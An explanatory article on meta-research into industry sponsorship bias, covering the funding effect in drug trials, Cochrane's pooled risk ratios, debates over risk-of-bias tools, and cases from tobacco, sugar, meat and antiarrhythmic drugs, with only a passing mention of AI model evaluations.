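# Industry sponsorship and biased research conclusions: the meta-research evidence and its bearing on AI safety evaluations

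## What it means to say that sponsorship biases research

Companies pay for much of the research on their own products. Studies funded by a company reach conclusions that favour its product more often than studies funded by others. Researchers have documented this pattern mainly in drug trials, but also in research on tobacco and the toxicity of chemicals. They disagree about whether the funding distorts the findings or companies simply choose to test products that work. The question also bears on artificial intelligence, where outside organisations often need a company's permission to test its models for dangerous behaviour.

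Suppose two companies each pay for a head-to-head trial, which compares two active treatments rather than a treatment and a placebo. Both trials compare the same newer statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, with the same older drug, but one company makes the newer drug and the other makes the older one. If it made no difference who paid, the newer drug should do about equally well in both trials. Lisa Bero, a researcher on industry influence, and her colleagues gathered real trials of this kind for *Factors Associated with Findings of Published Trials of Drug–Drug Comparisons* (2007). According to the summary in Catalog of Bias's *Industry Sponsorship bias*, the maker of the newer drug had paid for 65 of the trials, and 66% of those favoured the newer drug. The maker of the older drug had paid for 30, and 3 of those favoured the newer drug.

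The gap is very large, but we can't tell the cause from the gap alone, because the trials did not all compare the same two drugs.

### An association and its cause

A sponsor here is the company that pays for a study, or supplies something essential to it, and gains or loses by its outcome. The funding effect is the observed association between who paid for a study and what it found or concluded, whatever the cause. Sponsorship bias is the part of the funding effect that arises when sponsors' influence pulls findings away from the truth. Many writers do not distinguish the last two terms, and Catalog of Bias lists them as synonyms. Sheldon Krimsky distinguished them in *Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Bias Research?* (2012), describing the funding effect as a statistical correlation that people often attribute to bias.

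To establish a funding effect, researchers only have to sort studies by who paid for them and count how often each group reaches a given conclusion. A difference between the groups does not show that any particular study is biased. *Study finds conflicts of interest pollute science* quotes Krimsky describing the effect as one "on a population scale".

Sponsorship bias is much harder to establish, because nobody assigns sponsors to trials at random. Company trials and other trials may differ in their drugs, patients and research questions. A company might also choose to fund trials of products that it has good reason to expect to succeed. Those trials would then start without real uncertainty about which treatment is better (equipoise), and their results would favour the product even if nobody did anything wrong.

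The sociologist Sergio Sismondo still thinks it is safe to infer bias. In *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* (2021), he argues that non-industry funding does not skew results in any consistent direction, so a steady difference between industry-funded trials and others must come from the industry side. This seems hasty, because the two groups of trials may have tested different things even if publicly funded trials do not lean either way.

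Roig-Loscertales (2025), in *¿Hay un sesgo de financiación en la investigación biomédica?* ("Is there a funding bias in ..."), accepts that industry funding and research conclusions are associated but denies that anyone has shown the association to be a bias. The argument starts from the definition used by Cochrane, an international organisation that reviews medical evidence, which is that bias is a systematic error, or deviation from the truth, in results. If researchers repeated a biased study many times, the answers would be wrong on average. To count a feature of a study as a source of bias, one has to describe how it distorts results and show by measurement that it does. Letting doctors choose which patients get the new treatment meets both requirements, but according to Roig-Loscertales, company funding has not met them.

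Some of this dispute is about what "bias" means. Suppose a company tests its drug against too low a dose of a rival. Repeating the trial would give the same result, and that result would correctly show whether the drug beats the rival at that dose. On a strict reading of Cochrane's definition, the result contains no error. But the trial will mislead a doctor who takes it as evidence about the rival at its normal dose. Catalog of Bias counts this as bias, because its list of mechanisms includes questions whose answers are "true but misleading". According to Reutlinger (2020), research affected by sponsorship bias goes wrong when researchers make false claims about how strongly the data support a hypothesis. On this account, the low-dose trial would go wrong when the researchers wrote as if it had settled the question about the normal dose. The wider use of the word is probably more helpful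 to anyone who has to act on a study, though it makes bias harder to measure.

### Results and conclusions

A study can favour its sponsor in its results, its conclusions, or both. A favourable result is a measured outcome that supports the sponsor's product, usually a statistically significant one, meaning a difference larger than chance would readily produce. A favourable conclusion is the authors' stated judgement in support of the product.

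A trial can have a favourable conclusion without a favourable result. Suppose a trial compares a tablet for back pain with a placebo, and its main outcome is pain after twelve weeks on a 100-point scale. Pain falls by 22 points in the tablet group and by 20 points in the placebo group, a difference that chance could easily produce, so the result does not favour the sponsor. The authors still write in their last paragraph that the tablet is "an effective and well-tolerated option for many patients". That conclusion does favour the sponsor, and it may be the only part of the paper that a busy doctor reads.

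Researchers who study the funding effect therefore record results and conclusions separately, which also lets them check whether the conclusions follow from the data. For instance, *Association of funding and conclusions in randomized drug trials* (2003) examined whether the link between company funding and favourable conclusions in 370 trials only reflected better treatment effects or fewer adverse events.

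### How a meta-research study works

Meta-research examines how people fund, design and report studies and draw conclusions from them. Its unit of analysis is the study, just as the unit in a drug trial is the patient.

Sismondo explains that researchers typically pick an area of medicine or a class of drugs or devices and search the published literature, or take some other sample such as conference abstracts. They then classify each study's funding. *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* used four categories: any industry funding, only non-industry funding, no sponsorship, and no funding statement. (As its title indicates, the usual pattern does not hold everywhere.) The paper coded the sponsor's role and the authors' own financial ties separately.

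Classifying studies by sponsorship depends on what they disclose, and disclosure can be poor. Of the 192 statin trials that Bero and her colleagues collected, 95 declared industry funding, and only 20 of those described the sponsor's role. Under the current guideline for reporting trials, explained in *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), authors should report the sources of funding, other support such as free drugs, and what the funders did in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting. A separate item covers the authors' conflicts of interest.

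Researchers then code the results and conclusions under rules fixed beforehand. For the statin trials, a result counted as favourable if the newer drug outperformed its competitor, inconclusive if the difference was not statistically significant, and unfavourable if the older drug was significantly better. Conclusions are harder to code because they are prose. Ideally, two people code each paper independently, from a copy with the funding statement and authors' affiliations removed. A coder who knows which papers report company trials, and expects their conclusions to be oversold, may read an ambiguous sentence as favourable.

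Then the researchers compare the groups. Suppose they have 200 trials, with these (invented) conclusions:

| | Favourable | Not favourable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company-sponsored | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Other funding | 60 | 40 | 100 |

The share of favourable conclusions is 80% in the first row and 60% in the second. The risk ratio (RR) is the first share divided by the second, 0.80 / 0.60 = 1.33. Sponsored trials had favourable conclusions 1.33 times as often. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference. ("Risk" is a leftover from medicine, where the outcome is usually something bad.)

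Another sample of 200 trials would give a somewhat different ratio, so researchers report a 95% confidence interval (CI), the range of values reasonably compatible with the data, given the statistical model. The interval is usually calculated from the natural logarithm of the ratio, which here has a standard error of √(1/80 − 1/100 + 1/60 − 1/100), or about 0.096. Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors from the logarithm of 1.33, then converting back, gives an interval of 1.11 to 1.61. The interval excludes 1, so chance alone is a poor explanation of the difference, but this doesn't help determine which of the other explanations is right.

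Small studies give wide confidence intervals. *Funding source, trial outcome and reporting quality*, a pilot study of 100 trials, found that 30 of the 44 trials with only industry funding favoured the new treatment, compared with 15 of the 28 with only non-profit funding. The risk ratio is 1.27, with an interval of roughly 0.85 to 1.90, which is compatible with a large funding effect, no effect, or a modest effect in the opposite direction.

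The remedy is to pool many such studies in a meta-analysis. The simplest form is a weighted average of the logarithms of the ratios, in which each study's weight is 1 divided by its squared standard error, so that more precise studies count for more. Ten studies exactly like the pilot would together give the same ratio of 1.27, with an interval of about 1.12 to 1.44. Real studies vary more than that, and more elaborate methods allow for this variation. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), which Bero co-wrote, also reports a ratio of 1.27 for favourable efficacy results, with an interval of 1.17 to 1.37. Pooling reduces only random error, so it doesn't correct for any other differences between the sponsored and unsponsored research that the original studies compared.

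Many studies report an odds ratio instead, which is easy to misread. In the table above, the odds of a favourable conclusion are 80 to 20 for sponsored trials and 60 to 40 for the others, so the odds ratio is 4 / 1.5 = 2.67, twice the risk ratio. In *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022*, results favoured the sponsor in 279 of the 303 trials funded by industry alone (92%) and in 85 of the 106 funded partly by industry (80%). The odds ratio is 2.9, but the risk ratio is only about 1.15. When most trials in both groups are favourable, an odds ratio near 3 can correspond to a fairly small difference in how often results favour the sponsor.

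### Chance, fraud and conflicts of interest

Bias is error that stays in the same direction however many times researchers repeat a study. Random error tends to cancel out over many trials, because one trial may happen to enrol healthier patients in the treatment group and the next in the placebo group.

Fraud is deliberate deception, such as inventing or altering data, and it can produce bias. Sismondo lists data manipulation and the omission of adverse events among the practices that have occurred in company research. But most of the list consists of decisions that every trial requires, such as which doses to use, which patients to enrol and how long to follow them. A sponsor can make each of these decisions in its own favour without anyone lying.

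*Combating the Funding Effect in Science* (Krimsky, 2018) uses Thompson's definition of a conflict of interest as a set of conditions in which a secondary interest, such as financial gain, tends to unduly influence professional judgement about a primary one, such as a patient's welfare or the validity of research. A researcher who owns shares in a drug company therefore has a conflict when she studies its drug, even if everything she writes about it is accurate. Bias can also arise without a conflicted researcher. Sismondo points out that companies and their contractors design, analyse and write up most company-sponsored trials themselves, and a company that does so is simply acting in its own interest.

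Researchers can therefore get different answers depending on whether they count sponsorship or authors' conflicts of interest. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship*, a study of review articles on artificially sweetened drinks and body weight, found five reviews with favourable conclusions despite unfavourable results. All five had authors with financial conflicts of interest, but none was sponsored by industry, so a count by sponsor alone would have missed the connection.

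### Where the counting began

Concern about industry sponsorship predates the empirical research on it. In 1917 Torald Sollmann, a member of the American Medical Association's Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, warned about the secrecy and poor quality of the reports that drug makers sent to the council. Roig-Loscertales dates the empirical work from 1980, when Elina Hemminki examined the trials in applications to license psychotropic drugs in Finland and Sweden. Most of the trials had no control group, and many had never been published.

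A direct comparison by funding followed in 1986. It sorted 107 controlled trials by whether they favoured a new or a traditional therapy. Of the 37 trials with drug-company support, 33 favoured the new therapy (89%), compared with 43 of the other 70 (61%), a risk ratio of about 1.45. If funding and outcome were unrelated, a gap at least that large would turn up about twice in a thousand samples. The paper already identified several possible causes of the gap. Companies might have selected drugs likely to prove effective, some trials might have missed real differences, and investigators might have feared for their funding if they submitted unfavourable work. The term "funding effect" goes back to comparisons of this period. By Sismondo's account, researchers have published hundreds of such comparisons since the mid-1990s.

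### Where a sponsor can act

A count of outcomes cannot show at what point in a study the difference arose. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), the record of a workshop, describes methods that can. Researchers compare a trial's protocol, or the full report submitted to a regulator, with the published article. They also read internal company documents made public through lawsuits, and interview researchers and funders.

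Sponsorship can bias research at several stages. According to Medical Xpress (2017), the Cochrane reviewers named the framing of the question, the design and conduct of the study, the analysis of the data, selective reporting of favourable results and spin in the conclusions. In slides for the National Academies, Bero draws the stages as a cycle that runs from the research agenda through method and conduct to publication.

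Sponsorship can bias research at several stages, starting with the choice of which questions and researchers get funded. The next stage is design, which includes choosing what to compare the product with and at what dose. It then matters who holds the data, who analyses them and who writes the paper. Selective reporting can follow, which means publishing some studies, outcomes or analyses and not others because of what they show. Preregistration, the public recording of a study's primary outcome and methods before the results are known, makes it possible to catch some of this. Harms need to be checked separately, because a paper can report a drug's benefits accurately and leave out its side effects. Finally, the conclusion can contain spin, which is wording that makes results look more favourable than the data support.

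## What the pooled studies show

The risk ratio of 1.27 for favourable efficacy results is one of several that Cochrane reported in 2017. Andreas Lundh, Bero and three colleagues collected 75 papers that each compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other funding. By Sismondo's count, the papers cover more than 8,000 trials. The table gives the main ratios, the number of papers behind each, and Cochrane's grade for the certainty of the evidence (high, moderate, low or very low).

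| Outcome | Risk ratio (95% CI) | Papers | Certainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable efficacy results | 1.27 (1.17 to 1.37) | 25 | Moderate |
| Favourable conclusions | 1.34 (1.19 to 1.51) | 29 | Low |
| Conclusions that agree with the results | 0.83 (0.70 to 0.98) | 6 | No grade |
| Favourable harms results | 1.37 (0.64 to 2.93) | 4 | Very low |

An efficacy ratio of 1.27 means that if half of the other studies favour a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones will. The ratio compares how often results were favourable, not how large the benefit was, so it does not mean that drugs look 27% more effective in sponsored trials. Nineteen of the papers compared effect sizes, but they reported their data too differently for Cochrane to pool them.

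The ratio for conclusions is slightly higher, at 1.34. But it comes from a different set of papers and the two intervals overlap, so it doesn't show that sponsored conclusions are more skewed than sponsored results. The ratio for agreement between results and conclusions is better evidence. If conclusions match results in 90% of studies without industry sponsorship, a ratio of 0.83 implies that they match in about 75% of sponsored ones. But that ratio comes from only six papers, and the upper end of its interval is close to 1.

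Cochrane's 2017 estimate for harms is too imprecise to show whether sponsored studies differ from other studies, although the review describes their results as "similar". The confidence interval is so wide that sponsored studies might report favourable harms results a third less often than other studies, or nearly three times as often. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* reports that an earlier edition of the review, based on 48 papers, had found that sponsored studies were less likely to find harms.

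Lundh and his colleagues wrote that sponsorship "leads to" more favourable results and conclusions, but the ratios alone can't show that sponsorship is the cause. The evidence is also getting old. In August 2026, Cochrane still listed the 2017 edition as its review of the subject, and the main literature searches for that edition ended in February 2015.

### Earlier and later estimates

A 2003 review that Bero co-wrote pooled 18 comparisons and found an odds ratio of 4.05 (interval 2.98 to 5.51), which looks much larger than Cochrane's risk ratio of 1.27. Most of the gap comes from the choice of measure. If 60% of studies with other funding favour the product, an odds ratio of 4.05 means that about 86% of sponsored studies do, while a risk ratio of 1.27 means that 76% do. The 2003 review also mixed different kinds of research, with seven of its 18 comparisons covering cost-effectiveness studies.

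Another review from 2003 also found that company-funded research favoured the companies. It adds little independent support, because all five of the drug research comparisons it found are also in Bero's review.

Many of the papers behind these reviews examined trials published in journals, but Bourgeois, Murthy and Mandl examined 546 registered trials of drugs in five classes. *Randomised trials in context* (Pearce, Raman and Turner, 2015) reports that the outcome was favourable in 85% of the trials with an industry sponsor, 72% of those with a non-profit sponsor and 50% of those with a government sponsor. Among the non-profit trials, the share was 85% where a company had contributed, the same as in the industry trials, and 62% where no company had. This suggests that counting only the main sponsor can hide part of the funding effect.

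These counts don't measure how large the effects were. *Commercial funding and estimated intervention effects in randomized clinical trials* (Nejstgaard, Laursen and colleagues, 2023) combined eight studies that measured effect size. Each study compared commercially funded trials with other trials in the same meta-analyses, so the trials being compared tested similar treatments.

The measure is a ratio of odds ratios. If a drug multiplies the odds of death by 0.76 in commercial trials and by 0.80 in other trials, the ratio is 0.76 / 0.80 = 0.95. A ratio below 1 means that the commercial trials show more benefit. Across 264 meta-analyses and 2,725 trials, the pooled ratio was also 0.95, with an interval of 0.85 to 1.06, which is compatible with no difference between commercial and other trials.

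But the eight studies did not all sort trials the same way. Some recorded only who paid, and their pooled ratio was 1.06 (0.95 to 1.17). Others recorded whether there was a high risk that the funder had influenced the trial, and their ratio was 0.88 (0.79 to 0.97), meaning that high-risk trials exaggerated effects by 12% on average. Nejstgaard and colleagues planned this comparison in advance but say it still needs confirmation.

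Some of the same researchers have assembled a larger database, COMFIT, for this purpose. In *Combining meta-epidemiological study datasets on commercial funding of randomised clinical trials*, Nejstgaard, Lundh and colleagues note that earlier studies of funding were often at risk of confounding and reporting bias. A Peer Review Congress abstract gives a preliminary ratio of 0.90 (0.84 to 0.96) from the largest study in the database. This is not the project's main analysis and covers only about a fifth of the trials.

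Sponsored trials could have favourable results noticeably more often than other trials while showing only slightly larger effects. A larger trial can reach statistical significance with a smaller effect, so if companies run larger trials, more of their results will count as favourable even when the drug's effect is no larger.

The difference in effects also looks much bigger when researchers compare trials of unrelated treatments. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* covered trials published in three leading medical journals from 2013 to 2015. In cancer trials, the pooled odds ratio for a favourable outcome on the tested treatment was 1.89 with company funding and 1.13 with non-profit funding. Because the trials tested unrelated treatments, this gap doesn't show that company-funded trials exaggerated their effects.

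### Why sponsored trials pass the usual checks

Poor methods can bias a trial's results. Systematic reviewers look for them with a risk-of-bias tool, a checklist of questions such as whether patients were assigned to treatments at random, whether patients and assessors knew which treatment was given, and how many patients dropped out.

Sponsored trials do at least as well as others on checks of their methods. The Cochrane review found no difference in randomisation, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes. Satisfactory blinding (keeping people unaware of who got which treatment) was 1.25 times as common in sponsored studies (1.05 to 1.50, from 13 papers). The 2003 review included 13 papers that compared the quality of methods by funding, and none found that industry-funded research was worse.

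This is probably because the checks cover how well a trial answers its own question, and a sponsor can choose the question. Pearce and colleagues give the example of atopic eczema, for which researchers have counted at least 13 named severity scales, plus many modified and unpublished ones. A company could pick the scale on which its cream looks best and still randomise and blind the trial perfectly.

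Lundh, Bero and their colleagues concluded that there is an industry bias that standard risk-of-bias assessments cannot explain. Bero had already argued that the Cochrane tool should include funding source as a standard item, next to randomisation and blinding. Medical Xpress (2012) quotes her as saying that if sponsorship is an important source of bias, reviewers need better methods for "reporting, assessing and handling" it.

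Bero argued that funding source fits the definition of a bias and that empirical studies have shown its effect. Roig-Loscertales denies both claims. Bero also thought her opponents were wrong to assume that reviewers can identify every mechanism of bias, measure it perfectly and adjust for it in a meta-analysis. If reviewers can't do this, a trial's funding is a useful warning of influence they can't observe.

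Sterne (2013), in *Why the Cochrane risk of bias tool should not include funding source*, agreed that industry funding causes serious problems but thought that Bero's proposal to include it in the tool misjudged where they arise. Companies tend to have skilled professionals run their trials under detailed written procedures, and he saw little evidence that flawed methods or fraud were more common in these trials than in others. He attributed the problems mainly to unpublished trials, selectively reported outcomes and the choice of comparator.

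Published trials can be accurate even when other trials are missing. Sterne gave the example of the flu drug Tamiflu, where he saw little sense in rating the published trial results as biased, because the bias was in the meta-analysis, which almost certainly omitted negative studies. He proposed that reviewers always display conflicts of interest and assess missing evidence for the meta-analysis as a whole. If most of the evidence came from a company with an interest in the product, they should search especially hard for unreported results. For badly chosen comparators, he recommended network meta-analysis, which combines trials of many treatments to estimate how each compares with the others.

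Sterne seems right about where the error lies, and this affects what a reviewer should do. Marking down the published Tamiflu trials would not recover the missing ones. If companies have funded nearly all the trials of a drug, a funding item would lower almost every trial's rating without helping anyone choose between them. But his approach requires reviewers to find the unpublished trials and recognise the poor comparators, which they often can't do.

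Nejstgaard and colleagues found exaggerated effects in the studies that assessed the risk of funder influence, but not in those that only recorded who paid. A compromise may therefore be to rate the sponsor's role in a trial instead of the source of the money. Neither side's proposal does much about conclusions that don't match the results, but this matters less for a meta-analysis, which pools the results and can ignore the conclusions.

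Cochrane has largely followed Sterne on the tool. Guimarães, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *Conflicts of Interest and Industry Influence in Randomized Controlled Trials*, list the five domains of the newer version, RoB 2:

- the randomisation process
- departures from the intended treatment
- missing data
- measurement of the outcome
- selective reporting of results

Reviewers have to report funding, although it is not a domain. In 2010, only 46 of 151 eligible Cochrane reviews of drug trials reported the funding source of any trial they included. In 2012, Cochrane began requiring reviews to report each trial's funding source and its main researchers' financial interests. Its handbook now has a chapter, *Considering bias and conflicts of interest among the included studies*, on how funding and conflicts of interest may affect a study's design, conduct and reporting.

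Reviewers may also get better information about the sponsor's role. *SPIRIT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hróbjartsson, Boutron and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a trial's protocol state what the sponsor and funders will do in the design, conduct, analysis and reporting, and what authority they have over these activities.

### Tobacco, drinks and meat

The funding effect also appears in research on products other than medicines. Barnes and Bero (1998) examined why review articles on passive smoking reached different conclusions. *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?* (Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) cites Barnes and Bero among the work that identified industry involvement as an important source of bias in conclusions.

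Review articles are a useful test because reviews of the same question draw on much the same published research. If their conclusions differ by funding source, it is hard to attribute the difference to companies testing better products. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* found such a split among reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews funded by the sweetener industry had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 without industry funding. The four reviews funded by competitors in the sugar and water industries all reached unfavourable conclusions.

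The risk ratio for favourable results was 17.25, but this estimate is very uncertain because there were so few reviews (interval 2.34 to 127.29). The same paper cites a similar finding for sugary drinks, where reviewers with financial ties to food companies were five times as likely to find no association with weight gain (1.3 to 19.3).

Original studies of drinks show a similar pattern. Katan (2007), in *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?*, discusses an analysis of 206 publications on milk, soft drinks and fruit juice. None of the 16 intervention studies funded entirely by the industry that made the drink had an unfavourable outcome, compared with seven of the 19 with mixed funding or no industry funding.

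Teimouri and colleagues found a much larger gap in 500 studies of meat and health published between 2014 and 2023. Of the 78 studies with declared ties to the meat industry, 54 had favourable conclusions (69%), compared with 28 of the 323 studies without ties (9%). Only three of the 78 had unfavourable conclusions. Most of the industry money came from trade bodies, such as the American Beef Checkoff and Pork Checkoff programmes, rather than individual meat companies.

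The paper describes studies with industry ties as "16 times more likely" to favour meat. But that figure is an odds ratio (16.4), adjusted for study design and quality, and the unadjusted shares of favourable studies differ by a factor of about eight. Even that probably overstates the influence of funding, because the studies asked different questions. The researchers coded a conclusion as favourable if it reported increased nutritional value. A study of the iron in beef could therefore be coded as favourable and a study of bacon and bowel cancer as unfavourable without bias in either, and the adjustment did not account for topic.

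The meat studies also differ from the drug trials in how quality relates to industry ties. Meat studies with industry ties scored 61% for quality on average, compared with 80% for those without. Part of this gap arises because a larger share of the studies with ties were experiments, which generally scored lower.

### Specialties without a clear effect

In some areas of medicine, researchers have looked for a funding effect and not found one. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* (Probst, Grummich and colleagues, 2014) lists 11 studies of surgical research. Five found a significant association between industry funding and positive outcomes, and six did not. In one of the six, on head and neck cancer, industry-funded trials had positive outcomes less often than independent ones (35% compared with 51%).

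Differences in scope and size may partly explain why the 11 studies disagree. Four of the five that found a significant association included research of every design, while five of the six that did not were limited to controlled trials. The funding effect might be weaker in controlled trials, where researchers have less freedom to pick a flattering comparison. Most of the studies of controlled trials were also small, so they might have been too small to detect an effect. In five of the six studies without a significant association, industry-funded research still had positive outcomes more often, by 2 to 14 percentage points.

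Guimarães and colleagues reached a similar result for hand surgery. In 178 randomised trials from five journals, they found no significant association between funding and the primary outcome, which was favourable in 15 of the 32 industry-funded trials (47%) and 53 of the other 146 (36%). Those counts give a risk ratio of 1.29, almost the same as Cochrane's, but with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.84 to 1.98. With only 32 industry-funded trials, the study could easily have missed an effect of the usual size.

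The difference disappears or reverses in some comparisons, which is stronger evidence against a universal effect. In the animal research on statins, studies without industry sponsorship had the larger effects. *The association of funding source on effect size in randomized controlled trials* also found no difference by funding source in trials of devices and procedures. Cochrane, however, found no sign that the link between sponsorship and conclusions differed between drugs and devices, though only four papers allowed that comparison.

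### Problems with the counts

Poor disclosure can distort the comparison between industry-funded and other studies. In the research on sweetened drinks, 13 reviews disclosed no funding source, and the main analysis grouped them with reviews that had non-industry funding. If companies had secretly paid for some of them, this grouping would probably understate the funding effect. The meat studies give some reason to suspect hidden industry involvement, because 23% of the 99 studies with unclear industry ties had favourable conclusions, compared with 9% of studies without ties and 69% of studies with them. Conflict-of-interest declarations are also unreliable, since only 33 of the 63 studies with meat-industry funding included one.

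The counts also depend on the coding rules. For sweetened drinks, the researchers counted "the evidence is inconclusive" as favourable because it is consistent with the drinks having no effect on weight. This is defensible, since a company accused of selling a harmful product can benefit from doubt. But under this rule, 15 of the 23 reviews without industry funding had favourable conclusions. In a drug trial, where the company has to show that its product works, coders would normally treat an inconclusive result as a failure. Teimouri and colleagues classified conclusions before they knew about industry ties, but a second person checked only 10% of the classifications.

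Pooling is also difficult because papers define industry funding differently. Eleven of the papers in the 2003 review did not define it, and definitions in others ranged from a simple acknowledgement of company money to criteria that included free drugs or an author employed by the company. Some of the papers also covered the same studies, so the review drew on fewer independent studies than its list of papers suggests. For example, seven of the nine articles in one meta-analysis of oral contraceptives also appeared in another.

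The hardest problem is that the pooled studies addressed different questions. A ratio such as 1.27 averages over many drugs, comparators and outcomes, and the companies chose a large share of these.

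## Which questions and which researchers get funded

Funding can distort a body of evidence even if every study in it is sound. People judge a product from the studies that exist, and a company that pays for many of those studies can choose their topics. In the 1950s, for example, American tobacco companies set up an organization to fund research on smoking and health. *How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) describes its support for Wilhelm Hueper, a researcher at the National Cancer Institute who studied asbestos. Hueper's methods were good, and asbestos does cause lung cancer. The tobacco companies valued his work because evidence of other causes helped them obscure the role of cigarettes.

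*The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) calls this "industrial distraction". The research is real and may be important, but it draws attention away from the harm the sponsor's product does, and a risk-of-bias checklist would not catch the distraction.

### What companies choose to study

*The Influence of Industry Sponsorship on the Research Agenda* (Fabbri, Lai and colleagues, 2018) is a scoping review, which maps the research on a broad subject and does not pool estimates of a single effect. Fabbri and colleagues searched three databases up to September 2017 for studies, in any field, of how industry sponsorship influences the questions researchers ask. They excluded work that dealt only with later stages of research, such as methods or conclusions, which left 36 articles.

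Nineteen of the articles compared research topics by sponsor and showed that companies tend to favour work on products, processes and activities they can sell. Studies funded by food companies, for instance, were more likely to examine single nutrients than whole diets. Bero pointed out at the National Academies workshop that a company can change the nutrients in its products but makes no direct profit from a dietary pattern.

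Seven articles used internal company documents, which showed industries reshaping whole fields by prioritizing topics that supported their legal and policy positions. Bero's example is the Center for Indoor Air Research, which five tobacco companies funded. Its peer-reviewed projects dealt with subjects such as carpet fumes and whether office plants improve the air, and none focused on second-hand smoke. The center funded its work on second-hand smoke outside peer review, and the companies used that work in court cases.

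The last ten articles relied on surveys and interviews, in which researchers were generally aware that sponsors could influence their priorities.

The food industry similarly prefers topics that direct blame away from its products. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes another study by Fabbri, of projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% of the projects looked at physical inactivity as a health risk, compared with 10% for highly processed food. Outside health, *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) reports that research with industry ties leans towards certain topics.

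These counts show what companies pay for but don't show that research as a whole is lopsided, because public funders might cover the neglected topics. Some researchers cited in *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* argue that commercial involvement has not significantly skewed academic agendas. Surveying researchers can't settle this, since they may not notice what has influenced them. Internal documents are better evidence of what companies intended, but many became public through lawsuits, so they may come from unusually bad cases.

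### Comparisons between rival products

A doctor choosing between two drugs wants to know which works better, but a company that pays for a direct comparison risks showing that its own drug performs worse. In *Industry sponsorship and selection of comparators in randomized clinical trials*, Lathyris and colleagues (2010) measured how often large companies sponsor trials that involve only their own products. They analysed 577 randomised trials from the 15 companies with the most trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov in 2006.

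In 67% of these trials, a single company owned everything being tested. The share was naturally high in trials against a placebo (89%) and in trials of different doses or ways of giving the same treatment (81%), but it was still 47% among the 285 trials with another active comparator.

The paper also reports that "only 18 trials with two or more industry sponsors" compared products from different companies head-to-head. The total number of trials comparing rivals' products may be higher, because a company can test its drug against a rival's without the rival sponsoring the trial. Based on the ownership figures, at most about a third of the 577 trials could have compared products from different companies.

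If companies avoid a comparison, there may be nobody else to make it. *Head to head randomized trials are mostly industry sponsored*, a later study, found that industry dominates the literature on direct comparisons. Network meta-analysis can partly fill the gap, but its estimates are less direct evidence than a trial of one drug against the other. (Companies that do run such trials can still choose a weak rival or a poor dose.)

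### The sugar industry and heart disease

The best-known dispute about agenda-setting in nutrition concerns the Sugar Research Foundation, an American trade group. In 1965 it sponsored its first project on coronary heart disease, a literature review by nutrition scientists at Harvard. *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research* (Kearns et al., 2016) reconstructed the project's history from the foundation's internal documents.

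The foundation set the review's objective, contributed articles for it and received drafts. The review singled out fat and cholesterol as the dietary causes of heart disease and played down evidence that sugar also contributed. It appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* without disclosing the foundation's funding or involvement. According to Scientific American's *Sugar Industry Secretly Paid for Favorable Harvard Research*, the foundation's clear objective was to protect sugar's reputation.

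Another paper by Kearns and her colleagues, *Sugar industry sponsorship of germ-free rodent studies*, describes a rat experiment that the foundation funded from 1967 to 1971. One comparison suggested that eating sugar might be associated with higher levels of an enzyme linked to bladder cancer, and the foundation ended the project without publishing the results. Their *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* uses 319 documents to examine the industry's influence on a tooth-decay programme that the National Institute of Dental Research launched in 1971. This is a purer case of agenda-setting, because the industry was trying to influence a public institute's priorities.

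Two historians, Johns and Oppenheimer (2018), rejected the account of the heart disease review in *Was there ever really a "sugar conspiracy"?*, arguing that other scholars had misread the order of events. CUNY School of Public Health's *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat* (2018) explains that Mark Hegsted, who led the Harvard group, had already found that saturated fat raised cholesterol. He therefore had a scientific reason to emphasise fat. The historians found no "smoking gun", though they stressed that they were not defending the sugar industry. An opinion article, Washington Examiner's *The reality behind the ‘Big Sugar’ conspiracy theory*, adds that Hegsted later helped draft the 1977 dietary goals for the United States, which recommended cutting sugar consumption by 40%.

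In *The sugar industry's influence on policy*, Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) replied that the historians had based their criticism on news stories, press releases, a podcast and a commentary rather than the peer-reviewed papers.

The two accounts are probably more compatible than this exchange suggests. Hegsted's earlier findings make it less likely that the foundation bought his opinion, but they don't contradict the documents about what the foundation did. A trade group that wanted a review to emphasise fat had good reason to choose a scientist who already considered fat important. It is harder to tell whether the review changed the direction of nutrition research, since it was only one part of a larger debate.

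### Funding scientists whose methods already favour the product

Holman and Bruner (2017), in *Experimentation by Industrial Selection*, describe how a company can bias a field without changing any scientist's mind. It funds scientists whose honest methods already tend to favour its product. With that money, these scientists produce more research and train more successors, so their methods spread.

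Their main example is antiarrhythmic drugs, which treat irregular heartbeats. Around 1980, researchers disagreed about how to test them. Bernard Lown's group at Harvard counted deaths, which took years and was expensive. Joel Morganroth and others measured whether the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, which took only days or weeks. Drug companies funded the researchers who used the quicker measure. One of these researchers, R. A. Winkle, later identified potentially deadly side effects and began testing the drugs more rigorously, and the companies cancelled his contracts.

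Researchers who kept the companies' support published many papers, wrote textbooks and sat on government advisory panels. The measure they used gradually became the default, even among researchers without industry money. In 1989 a large randomised trial showed that the drugs greatly increased the risk of death. Holman and Bruner cite an estimate that the drugs had killed tens of thousands of people, perhaps hundreds of thousands. Yet Morganroth's views had been much the same before he worked with the companies.

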